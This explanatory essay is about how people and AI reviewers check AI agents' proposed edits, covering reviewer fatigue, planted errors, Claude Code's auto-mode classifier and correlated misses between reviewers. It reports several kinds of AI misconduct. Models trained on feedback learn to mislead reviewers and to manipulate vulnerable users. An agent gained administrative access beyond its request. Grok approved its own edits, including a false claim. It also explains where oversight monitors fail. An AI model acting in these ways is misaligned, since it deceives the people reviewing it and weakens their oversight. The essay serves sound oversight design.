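The purchasing manager will usually read the agent's argument for an edit before deciding on it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a person trying to persuade them, and rate it again. Elite competitive debaters moved participants' views by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

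AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote about 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54. When limited to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

Participants could barely tell when the claims were wrong. The share of inaccurate claims they heard had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. So a manager who judges an edit by how well the agent argues for it probably can't judge it independently.

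The experiment did not test reviewers, though. The AI had instructions to persuade, the participants had no duty to check its claims, and the topics were mostly political. A manager who opens the sources and knows the supplier should do better, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a belief document, however, an edit stays on the page even after the manager who accepted it is no longer convinced. To limit how much the agent's argument sways the manager, the team could cap its length and have the manager write down an estimate before reading it.

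### What the document should record

The purchasing team could keep its belief about supplier X as an entry with separate fields instead of a paragraph.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | X will file for bankruptcy by 31 December 2027 |
| Confidence | 60% |
| Evidence for | Two late deliveries (delivery log); possible credit cut (trade newspaper; a second article repeats the first) |
| Evidence against | Large hospital order (contract notice) |
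| Dissent | Priya, 35%: a warehouse move caused the delays |
| Last change | Reason, new evidence and approver |
| Last full review | Date, reviewer and confidence at that time |

Each piece of evidence should link to its original source, so that the finance team's summary can't count as support for the page it came from. This is sometimes difficult because the original source is inaccessible. DiResta found that official election websites often block bots, so her AI writer had to rely on journalists' accounts of what officials had said, and several of those accounts may share one origin. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* suggests recording which passages support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. With that record, the team could find every conclusion that relied on the newspaper's report if the newspaper withdrew it.

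Software should also log what the agent read, because agents don't reliably declare their sources. In the shared-memory tests, agents running on the model Qwen never declared that they had used the store.

A separate field for confidence makes changes easy to track and prevents edits like 5 and 6, which replaced 70% with a word and then the word with 75%. The confidence recorded in this field is different from an agent's confidence in its own edit. In *The Proposal Queue Safety Net*, IT Lackey describes akm, a tool that keeps agents' knowledge in a reviewed store and gives each proposal a score between 0 and 1. An agent could be 95% sure that it had summarised an article correctly and still think X only 60% likely to fail.

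Whoever changes the confidence figure should name either new evidence or a mistake in the earlier reasoning. "Keeps company documents consistent" is neither, so under this rule edit 10 could not have raised the figure. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that tested shared memory) proposes software that limits or blocks large changes backed by weak evidence. But none of the ten edits was large, so the limit should apply to the total change since the last full review. If the software required a new review whenever confidence had moved by ten points, it would have stopped the agent at edit 3.

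Dissent should stay on the page until the dissenter withdraws it or new evidence resolves it. The end of the warehouse move doesn't show that Priya was wrong about what caused the delays. A company can't recruit dozens of raters as X does, but it could require approval from two people who tend to disagree about suppliers. That would slow decisions, and a stubborn reviewer could block a change that the evidence supports.

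Someone should also review the whole document at regular intervals and compare it with the version from the last full review. The reviewer should estimate each probability from the listed evidence before looking at the current figure. Software can do part of this. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026) describes a wiki in which a language model periodically checks for unsupported facts and for contradictions between pages. Such a check could flag the "shortage of cash", but not the finance team's summary, because the summary agrees with the page it came from.

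Over several years, the team can also check its probabilities against what happened. If it gave 20 unrelated claims a 90% chance each and those figures were right, 12 or fewer would come true less than one time in a thousand. If only 12 came true, the team would know that its document was overconfident, even if every edit had looked reasonable at the time.

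## Why do reviewers approve without looking, and what helps?

Reviewers approve bad proposals partly because most proposals are fine, which makes checking feel pointless, and partly because there are often more than anyone has time to read. They may also miss a mistake because it comes at the end of a long change or is a kind that nobody told them to look for. Each cause has a possible remedy, but researchers have tested few of them on proposals from AI agents. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory search tasks, hospitals and reviews of code written by people.

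| Cause | Remedy | Where the evidence comes from | Tested on agents' proposals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad proposals are rare | Planted errors with feedback | Visual search in the laboratory | No |
| Too many requests for approval | Fewer requests | Permission prompts in Claude Code | Only on prompts |
| Attention fades in a long change | Smaller changes, varied order | Reviews of people's code | No |
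| Reviewers don't know what to look for | Specific instructions | Reviews of people's code | No |
| The second checker has seen the first answer | Independent checks | Hospitals, with very few independent checks | No |
| The proposal lacks evidence | Tests, a reason and a responsible person | A survey of reviewers, and small tests with agents' finished answers | Partly |
| The agent has learned to win approval | Rewards based on later results | Simulated shopping advice | No |

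### Bad proposals are rare

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people looked for a target among other objects. They missed it 7% of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30% of the time when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

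If reviewers of documents behave the same way, they will catch a smaller share of an agent's mistakes as it gets more accurate. Readers would still be better off with the more accurate agent. With Wolfe's figures, reviewers would approve 35 bad proposals out of every 1,000 proposals if half were bad, and 3 if 1% were bad. Making the agent's errors 50 times rarer would therefore make the errors that reach readers only about 12 times rarer.

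In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with rare and common targets. They attributed most of the misses to drifting attention rather than to another explanation, that people who expect to find nothing stop looking sooner.

Several obvious remedies have done little to stop people missing rare targets when they search images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attempts. Making people wait before answering didn't solve the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Filming people helped them find more targets overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare. An "Accept" button that stays grey for ten seconds also forces a delay, so it probably wouldn't help much.

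Adding extra targets works better. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary screens contained a T. For about half the students, the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that all contained a T, and circled it after the student answered. The others got a block of 50 extra screens halfway through, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens than they did without the extra screens, and false alarms stayed below about 2%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an older experiment in which bursts of frequent targets also helped, but false alarms rose.

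The extra targets have to resemble the real ones. When students looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared on the extra screens. The extra screens seem to work by making targets feel more common, and a further experiment suggested that feedback alone did not explain the benefit.

Airports already do something similar. As Becker and colleagues explain, software in many countries projects a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners immediately if they find it. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must retrain. Airports have mainly used the system for training and monitoring, so its use isn't evidence that it helps screeners find more real weapons.

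Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, uses the same idea in a setting closer to a proposal queue. Volunteers review other users' posts and suggested edits, and the site mixes in test items with known answers. It tells reviewers immediately when they fail a test, and suspends them from reviewing if they fail too many. Some volunteers complain that the tests are easy to recognise or have the wrong answer. The site doesn't seem to have published figures on whether the tests help reviewers catch more problems.

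Suppose the manager reviews 20 edits a day to the staff handbook and 1% of them are bad, or about one a week. Two planted errors a day would raise the share of bad edits to 10% and, at ten minutes each, take 20 minutes a day. They would also provide a way to measure the catch rate, since after 60 working days the manager would have seen 120 planted errors, enough to estimate a catch rate of 40% to within about nine percentage points.

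The planted edits should copy mistakes the agent makes, such as missing the line about Dublin. Planting gibberish would only teach the manager to look for gibberish. The software must also discard a planted edit if the manager approves it, or the test will put errors into the handbook.

Nobody seems to have tested whether planting errors among an agent's proposals makes reviewers check them more carefully. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants found more silent defects after seeing their earlier results. They also had more practice by then, so feedback may not explain all of the improvement.

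### More proposals than time

Suppose the handbook agent submits 60 proposals a day and a proper check takes ten minutes. Checking them all would take ten hours, longer than the manager's working day. If the manager has two hours for the job, 12 proposals get a proper check. The manager can leave the other 48 waiting, which creates a backlog of 240 by Friday, or approve them unread. If the manager approves them unread, picks the 12 at random, and a proper check catches 60% of bad proposals, the review catches 12% of bad proposals overall.

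The company has to reduce the number of proposals, add reviewers or make each check quicker. Telling this manager to be more careful would make things worse, because careful checks take longer. A cap of 12 proposals a day would limit the queue to what the manager has time to check, and the agent could submit the most important ones first. Other pages would stay out of date for longer.

Code reviewers report the same pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* surveyed 239 people who had reviewed code, and 78% said that the number of pull requests needing review had grown since AI-written ones became common in their projects. Among the 200 who described a specific change in how they worked, 45% had started to limit what they would review. Some asked for smaller changes or for the problem to be discussed first, and some stopped reviewing a change until it met basic conditions. The survey doesn't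 show whether these limits helped reviewers catch more errors.

### Turning off the prompts

People who face too many approval requests often find a way to stop them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets it run some commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

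Many of these rules allow far more than they seem to. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a program such as Python, though it isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. A user who allows every Python command to avoid approving the same test repeatedly also allows almost anything else, because a Python program can delete files or send data to another computer.

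Anthropic's remedy was auto mode, in which the classifier takes over most approvals and Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run any code. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted the mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permission checks entirely. The classifier has blocked an action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic sees this as evidence that the mode is useful, but some of the blocked actions may have been harmless. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

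These figures concern permission prompts, but reviewers can bypass a proposal queue in similar ways. The handbook manager could turn on automatic merging for anything the agent calls a "minor correction", and the agent might describe the change from "five" to "ten" that way. If the company wants to merge some edits unread, software should select them by what they change rather than by how the agent describes them. For example, it could require review for any edit that alters a number.

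### Attention fades in a long change

In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. They planted one defect in the first file and an unrelated one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants.

One defect denied a discount to some customers who were entitled to it. When its file came first, 34 of 56 participants (61%) found the defect, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The other defect, a missing line, gave British customers the wrong shipping cost. Participants found it 52% of the time when its file came first and 43% when the file came last, a difference that could be due to chance.

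Every participant had one defect in the first file and one in the last, so the two results can be combined. Thirty-four participants found only the defect in the first file, and 16 found only the one in the last. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. About three quarters said afterwards that a defect's position hadn't affected them, so reviewers probably don't know they need to compensate for it.

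The effect looks much smaller in project records. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests. They counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix for that file. Of the files in first position, 56.7% had a hidden bug, compared with 61.5% in 30th position. The measure is crude because the later fix may be unrelated to the earlier change.

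Files in medium-sized pull requests had a lower hidden-bug rate than files in small or large ones. The rate was above 60% in pull requests of two or three files, 35% in those of ten files, and above 59% in those of 20 or more. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may lack the context a reviewer needs. Another possibility is that developers fix a troublesome file in a series of small steps, so one small pull request often precedes another fix. The records can't distinguish between these explanations, but the pattern is still a reason not to split changes as finely as possible.

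Each extra file in a pull request lowered the odds that any particular file received a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, a file in a ten-file pull request has about half the odds of one in a two-file pull request.

Complexity may matter as well as length. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept suggested code changes. They accepted more of the wrong changes when the code was more complex, and labelling a change as AI-written made no clear difference.

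For the handbook, these results favour proposals that each make one complete change. The order of the pages is also easy to vary. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so "annual leave" would always come near the top and "working hours" near the bottom. Shuffling the list wouldn't necessarily help the manager catch more errors overall, but it would stop the same pages from getting the least attention every time. Software could also put changed numbers first, when the manager is most alert.

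### Reviewers look for what they are asked to find

In a study of planted security flaws by Braz and colleagues, reviewers did far better when asked to look for security problems. The researchers also tested whether adding a checklist helped. Some reviewers received only the instruction to focus on security, while others also received either a general security checklist or a short one tailored to the change and its flaws. Neither checklist made a significant difference beyond the instruction, even though the software warned reviewers about any item they had left unanswered.

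This is probably because reviewers weren't thinking about security until somebody mentioned it. Similar instructions have helped people write more secure code. Braz and colleagues describe a study in which 40 computer science students had to build a system for storing passwords. None of the 20 who received no instruction about security stored the passwords safely, while 12 of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution achieved at least some security.

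A checklist may still help if it contains information the reviewer would otherwise have to look up. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants caught more of an agent's wrong answers with a list of its requirements and assumptions than with a flowchart of its steps, though the questions also differed. An item such as "assumes the memo applies to every office" gives the handbook manager something more specific to check than a box marked "accuracy checked".

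An instruction also has to match the errors the agent makes. "Compare every number with its source" would lead the manager to check the leave limit, but it wouldn't help them catch an edit that deletes a condition from a sentence. The company could review the agent's past mistakes every few months and update the instruction to fit them.

### A second checker who has seen the answer

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required two nurses to check 3,563 of these doses. The nurses checked only 36 (1%) independently. For 92.5%, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers call a primed check.

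When the rules required a double check, doing one did not significantly change the number of errors. The odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so a moderate benefit remains possible. Each check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

Optional double checks, however, were associated with fewer errors. Nurses chose to do one for 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 0.71 times as high as for doses without one. Nurses may have looked harder at doses they were unsure about, or more careful nurses may have asked for more checks. The study included only 36 independent checks, too few to show how well those work.

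Other evidence on double checks is also weak. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality, and only one of those three linked double checks to fewer errors. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that a double check could have stopped before the simulated patient received the drug, but none was stopped. In 14 of these cases, the nurses had discussed the incorrect step without noticing the mistake.

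In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, nurses say they treat the second signature as a formality because they lack staff and time, or because they already know the medicine well. One nurse said of a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The handbook manager could easily feel the same about an agent that has been right 200 times.

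As at Citibank, a second checker adds little if both people miss the same errors. Let *m* be the share of errors that each of them misses, and *ρ* the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The share that both miss is

*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*).

If two reviewers each miss 40% of the errors, together they catch 84% when their misses are unrelated, 72% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5, and 60%, the same as one reviewer alone, when the correlation is 1.

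*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* describes how to keep two nurses' checks of a dose separate. The second nurse compares the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's check.

A proposal shows the reviewer the agent's answer first. A manager who sees "ten" in green as the proposed edit and then opens the memo will probably look for the word "ten", find it and stop reading. To get an independent check, the software could show the manager the memo and ask "How many days can staff carry over, and where?" before revealing the edit. If the manager writes "ten in Dublin, five elsewhere", the disagreement with the agent's edit is obvious.

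This takes longer than an ordinary review, so a company could use it only for edits that would do real harm if they were wrong. Nobody seems to have tested it on agents' proposals. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that doing the task again doesn't always work.

### What reviewers say they need

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reviewers selected from a list what they want from an AI-written pull request before they start reviewing it. Two thirds (66.5%) wanted it to pass its tests, 57% wanted a clear description of its purpose, and 42% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19% said they applied the same criteria regardless of authorship. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague, generic description, which 65% selected.

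Rahman and colleagues report other answers from what is evidently the same survey, which asked people what most often convinces them that they have checked a change enough to approve it. For human-written code, the most common answer was tests that cover the risky behaviour (41%). For AI-written code, it was having reasoned through all the critical cases themselves (55%, compared with 29% for human-written code). One worry was that an agent can write shallow tests along with faulty code, so passing those tests is weak evidence that the code works.

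Faced with doubts they couldn't resolve in time, 44% of respondents said they would block approval of an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a person's change. To check complicated AI-written logic, 20.5% said they partly rewrote it, which comes close to an independent check.

These are self-reports, and recorded behavior looks less strict. Reviewers in AIDev approved agents' changes more often as they gained experience. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, practitioners believed they had read AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't show it. The survey's respondents also chose to take part, so they may care more about review than most people do.

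Practitioners are just as divided in their public writing. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help analyse 3,100 articles and Reddit threads about code review, and built a causal model from the arguments in them. Its main claim is that an agent can improve or damage a project's software, depending on the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises review. The model is a set of hypotheses to test, because the documents record opinions and some may be AI-written.

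A proposal template could meet most of these requests. For the handbook edit, the template would have the agent quote the memo passage that supports the change, list the offices the passage covers, say what it checked, and name who requested the change. The quotation should link to that passage in the memo so that the manager can read the lines around it, because an agent that missed the line about Dublin will also leave it out of its summary.

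### Agents trained to win approval

A template also gives an agent more ways to persuade. This becomes a problem if the developer trains the agent by rewarding it whenever a reviewer accepts a proposal, because the agent can then earn more reward either by being right more often or by making its mistakes harder to notice.

Let *b* again be the share of proposals that are bad, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of good proposals that reviewers reject. The approval rate, which is also the agent's average reward, is then

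1 − *f* − *b*(*c* − *f*).

Suppose 20% of proposals are bad, reviewers catch 40% of those, and they reject 5% of the good ones. The table compares two things the agent might learn.

| | Bad proposals | Catch rate | Approval rate | Bad proposals approved, per 100 submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 40% | 88% | 12 |
| Agent makes half as many mistakes | 10% | 40% | 91.5% | 6 |
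| Agent's mistakes become half as easy to catch | 20% | 20% | 92% | 16 |

Hiding mistakes raises the approval rate slightly more here than avoiding them, and a company that tracks only that rate would welcome either result. The weaker the reviewers, the less the agent gains from being right. If they reject good and bad proposals equally often (*c* = *f*), *b* drops out of the formula and accuracy has no effect on the approval rate.

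In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. They asked people to judge a model's answers within a few minutes, both before and after the model had this training. The training made people more likely to approve the answers but didn't make the answers more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming tasks.

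Those models were small and are now very old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current agents mislead reviewers, but the incentive is the same. Later in 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An agent trained on acceptances might similarly learn which reviewers never open the source.

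A developer can reduce the problem by rewarding an agent for how its changes turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained shopping assistants on ratings given after the rater saw a simulated outcome of the purchase. These assistants served users better than ones trained on immediate ratings. For a handbook, a developer could similarly reward an edit only after someone had compared it closely with its source, or after several months without a correction. Waiting alone is a weak test, because an edit with an error that nobody notices would still earn the reward.

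A company that buys its agent usually can't control how the developer trained it, but it can remeasure its reviewers' catch rate whenever the model changes. It should also replace its planted errors from time to time. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the trained programming model made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for, so reviewers who still catch last year's planted errors may be missing the new agent's real ones.

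## Can another AI do the reviewing?

An AI reviewer can check 200 handbook edits overnight, and it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, far more than the testers refused. But an AI reviewer can make the same mistakes as the agent it checks, and it can't find the error in the leave limit unless it reads the memo.

Companies use AI reviewers in three main ways. An AI can approve routine changes and block the rest or pass them to a person. The handbook's spelling corrections would then go straight onto the page, and the manager would see only the edit to the leave limit. An AI can also comment on every proposal while a person decides, so the manager would see each edit with a list of possible problems. Or an AI can decide alone, and the manager would learn about an edit only by reading the page.

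### How auto mode clears routine actions

Claude Code's auto mode is a well-documented example of an AI that approves routine work, although it checks an agent's actions rather than its finished proposals. According to Anthropic, actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead without a check. So do actions allowed by a narrow rule the user has written, and edits to files inside the project folder, because people can inspect and undo those later with version control. An AI classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder.

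The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. That text therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve something. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier also did worse when it received this extra text.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions, including destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using credentials or services the user never mentioned, and bypassing review. Pushing changes straight to a project's main branch counts as bypassing review because it would turn a proposal into a direct write. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude had to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control. Comparing the request with the action was enough for the classifier to detect the mismatch.

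The check starts with a quick yes-or-no pass that leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both passes together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second pass also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate with both passes could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These figures describe an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since strengthened.

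In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking an agent to "clean up the PR" does not authorise it to overwrite the branch's history.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if there is no user to ask. Letting the agent carry on after a block matters because many blocks are probably false alarms. If one in 1,000 checked actions is dangerous, then at the rates above the classifier would block about five harmless actions for every dangerous one it caught.

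Auto mode would not stop the handbook agent's mistake. The page is inside the project folder, so the edit would never reach the classifier. Even if it did, the classifier would not receive the memo. Withholding what the agent has read helps when judging whether an action is dangerous, but a reviewer checking whether "ten" is correct needs that material.

An AI can also sort a queue of proposed edits and leave the decisions to people. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) covers 3.9 million edits that users suggested to other people's posts, of which reviewers rejected 15.7%. It proposes ranking edits by their risk of rejection so that people can review the riskiest first. Rejected edits tended to change more text, but most other differences in the content of the posts were small. A ranking trained on reviewers' past decisions would also give low priority to any kind of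 error they have always missed.

### Auto mode in real sessions

Among real Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and on how harmful it was. A harm score of 0 meant something easily undone, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

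Serious harm meant a score of 7 or more, but auto mode also did better at every other level that Anthropic tested.

The 6.3% and 2.4% are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions, 63 would contain serious harm. If they flagged 3,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because those ran for longer, 72 would. Auto mode would then have caused slightly more serious harm overall, despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions the systems flagged in each mode.

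Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Its engineering post calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves each action. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the launch announcement, recommends using the mode in isolated environments.

Approving actions automatically can also create more results to review. At the teams and larger companies that have adopted auto mode, its users produce about 25% more pull requests, which someone still has to review.

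### How many bugs can an AI reviewer find?

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* tests AI reviewers on a recent benchmark called CRBugBench. The benchmark uses bugs that people found in 98 open-source projects, each traced to the pull request that introduced it. The AI reviewers examined these pull requests without being told that they contained bugs. A reviewer passed if one of its first five comments identified the bug.

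Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, found 71.9% of the bugs in the benchmark. The best result five months earlier was 47.7%, and stronger models have come out since the test. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging the code, and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. An AI reviewer can therefore find many errors that people initially missed, although the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

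Performance fell by up to 25.5% on code from private company projects, partly because more of the bugs there depended on information outside the changed lines, as the leave limit does. Reviewers also did worse on large changes, and some were misled by a description of what a change did. Prompting a reviewer to explore more of the code raised detection by up to 5.8% and cost about 10% more. Using several agents together helped slightly less and cost more than five times as much as a single agent.

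CRBugBench doesn't penalise a reviewer for wrong comments. *CR-Bench* (2026) reports that AI reviewers either keep their comments precise and risk missing serious defects, or catch more defects but bury them among unusable comments. Its successor, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), therefore uses 584 pull requests with known defects to measure how often a reviewer finds the defect and what share of its comments are useful, both of which a company needs to know when choosing an AI reviewer.

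### What people do with an AI's comments

If a manager catches 40% of an agent's errors and an AI reviewer finds 64% of the rest, together they could catch about 78%, assuming the manager acts on every correct comment.

In practice, people don't adopt most of the code that AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025. It counted a suggestion as adopted if the code moved closer to it and the change remained in the merged version. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

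| | AI reviewers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Code suggestions | 88,011 | 25,673 |
| Share adopted | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Number adopted | about 14,600 | about 14,500 |
| Number not adopted | about 73,400 | about 11,200 |

Developers adopted almost the same number of suggestions from AI reviewers as from people, but they rejected or ignored more than six times as many from AI reviewers. If the handbook manager had to read five comments to find one worth acting on, they might soon stop reading them.

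AI reviewers and people also comment on different things. More than 95% of the AI comments suggested an improvement or pointed out a defect, usually with a fix attached. People did this too, but in 31% of their comments on human-written code they were trying to understand the change, for example by asking why somebody had removed a line. Some of their comments passed on knowledge about the project, and developers adopted 76% of the suggestions in those comments. A person reviewing the handbook might ask "Does this apply to Leeds?", a kind of question AI reviewers rarely asked.

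The different subjects don't explain the gap in adoption, because developers adopted only 17% of the AI's suggestions about defects and 54% of people's. Zhong and colleagues read 383 unadopted AI suggestions that somebody had replied to. Of these, 29% were wrong and 16% were unnecessary. In 24% of cases, the developer had fixed the problem another way, so the comment may have been useful even though the suggested code wasn't. Most AI comments got no reply, so it's unclear why developers ignored them. The AI reviewers were 2025 products, and newer ones may be right more often.

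*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* summarises a controlled study that tested more directly whether the comments help. Expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no more severe ones, and they saved no time. The comments had drawn their attention to the places the AI mentioned. An AI reviewer that lists six awkward sentences in the handbook could likewise distract the manager from the leave limit.

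### Do two AIs miss the same errors?

A second AI reviewer, like a second person, adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad proposals, 1% (0.1 × 0.1) get past both when their misses are unrelated, and 10% do when they miss the same ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for two checkers gives 5.5% getting past both.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that AI authors and reviewers from the same model family are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because they share training data and design. Such pairings are common when AI reviews agents' work. Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI reviewed an agent's code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

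The most direct test is *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026). Song planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts and were apparently produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%.

Two reviews overlapped less when different models did them than when the same model did both. With the same model, both reviews found about 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. With different models, that share was between 37% and 46%. A rough calculation from Song's figures gives a correlation of about 0.5 between the misses of two same-model reviews. Not all of that correlation comes from shared blind spots, since some errors are hard for any reviewer to find.

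The experiment doesn't show that using a different model as the reviewer is what improves the review. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the stronger reviewer. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the original model reviewing itself. The records of the same-model reviews lack the model's original output, which makes that half of the comparison harder to trust.

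Changing the developer may not remove the overlap either. Song describes a 2025 study in which Kim and colleagues tested more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, so the overlap may grow as models improve. People's errors aren't necessarily independent of an AI's, since Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed.

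Giving the reviewer different information could matter more than using a different model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* points out that a reviewer with only the code can only check the code against itself. In the handbook example, a second AI that sees only the edit can confirm that "ten" is grammatical, but a copy of the same model that reads the memo afresh might notice that it mentions Dublin.

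Song's results support this only weakly, because withholding the original request made almost no difference to the strongest reviewer. Many of Song's planted errors, such as inconsistencies within a document, were visible without the request. A reviewer would need the request to catch a wrong leave limit, because the page would make sense with either number.

### When an AI decides alone

*Admitted Is Not Effective* (2026) describes an automatic reviewer that does receive evidence. After every ten pull requests, an agent proposes changes to a shared document of rules for other agents, and must cite past review comments in support. A program confirms that the comments exist and limits the number of changes. A language model then judges whether the comments demonstrate the problem that the changes are meant to fix. In a trial, the researchers submitted a deliberately unsupported proposal five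 times, and the model rejected it each time. Five rejections are too few to rule out a 45% miss rate for that proposal, and they are weak evidence of how the model would handle more believable ones.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, uses an AI reviewer on a much larger scale. The language model Grok writes the articles, people can only suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to accept them. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with Wikipedia, where contributors can change articles directly and undo one another's work. If Grok has a blind spot, it affects every article at once, whereas Wikipedia's many editors have different blind spots.

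Grok soon became the main proposer as well, submitting more than three quarters of the suggestions by early 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). It accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of people's. It rejected one of its own suggestions, about a politician's refusal to give an interview, on the grounds that the change would add a minor personal conflict to the article. A day after the release of Epstein files that mentioned Elon Musk, it proposed adding to his entry that the files had never mentioned him.

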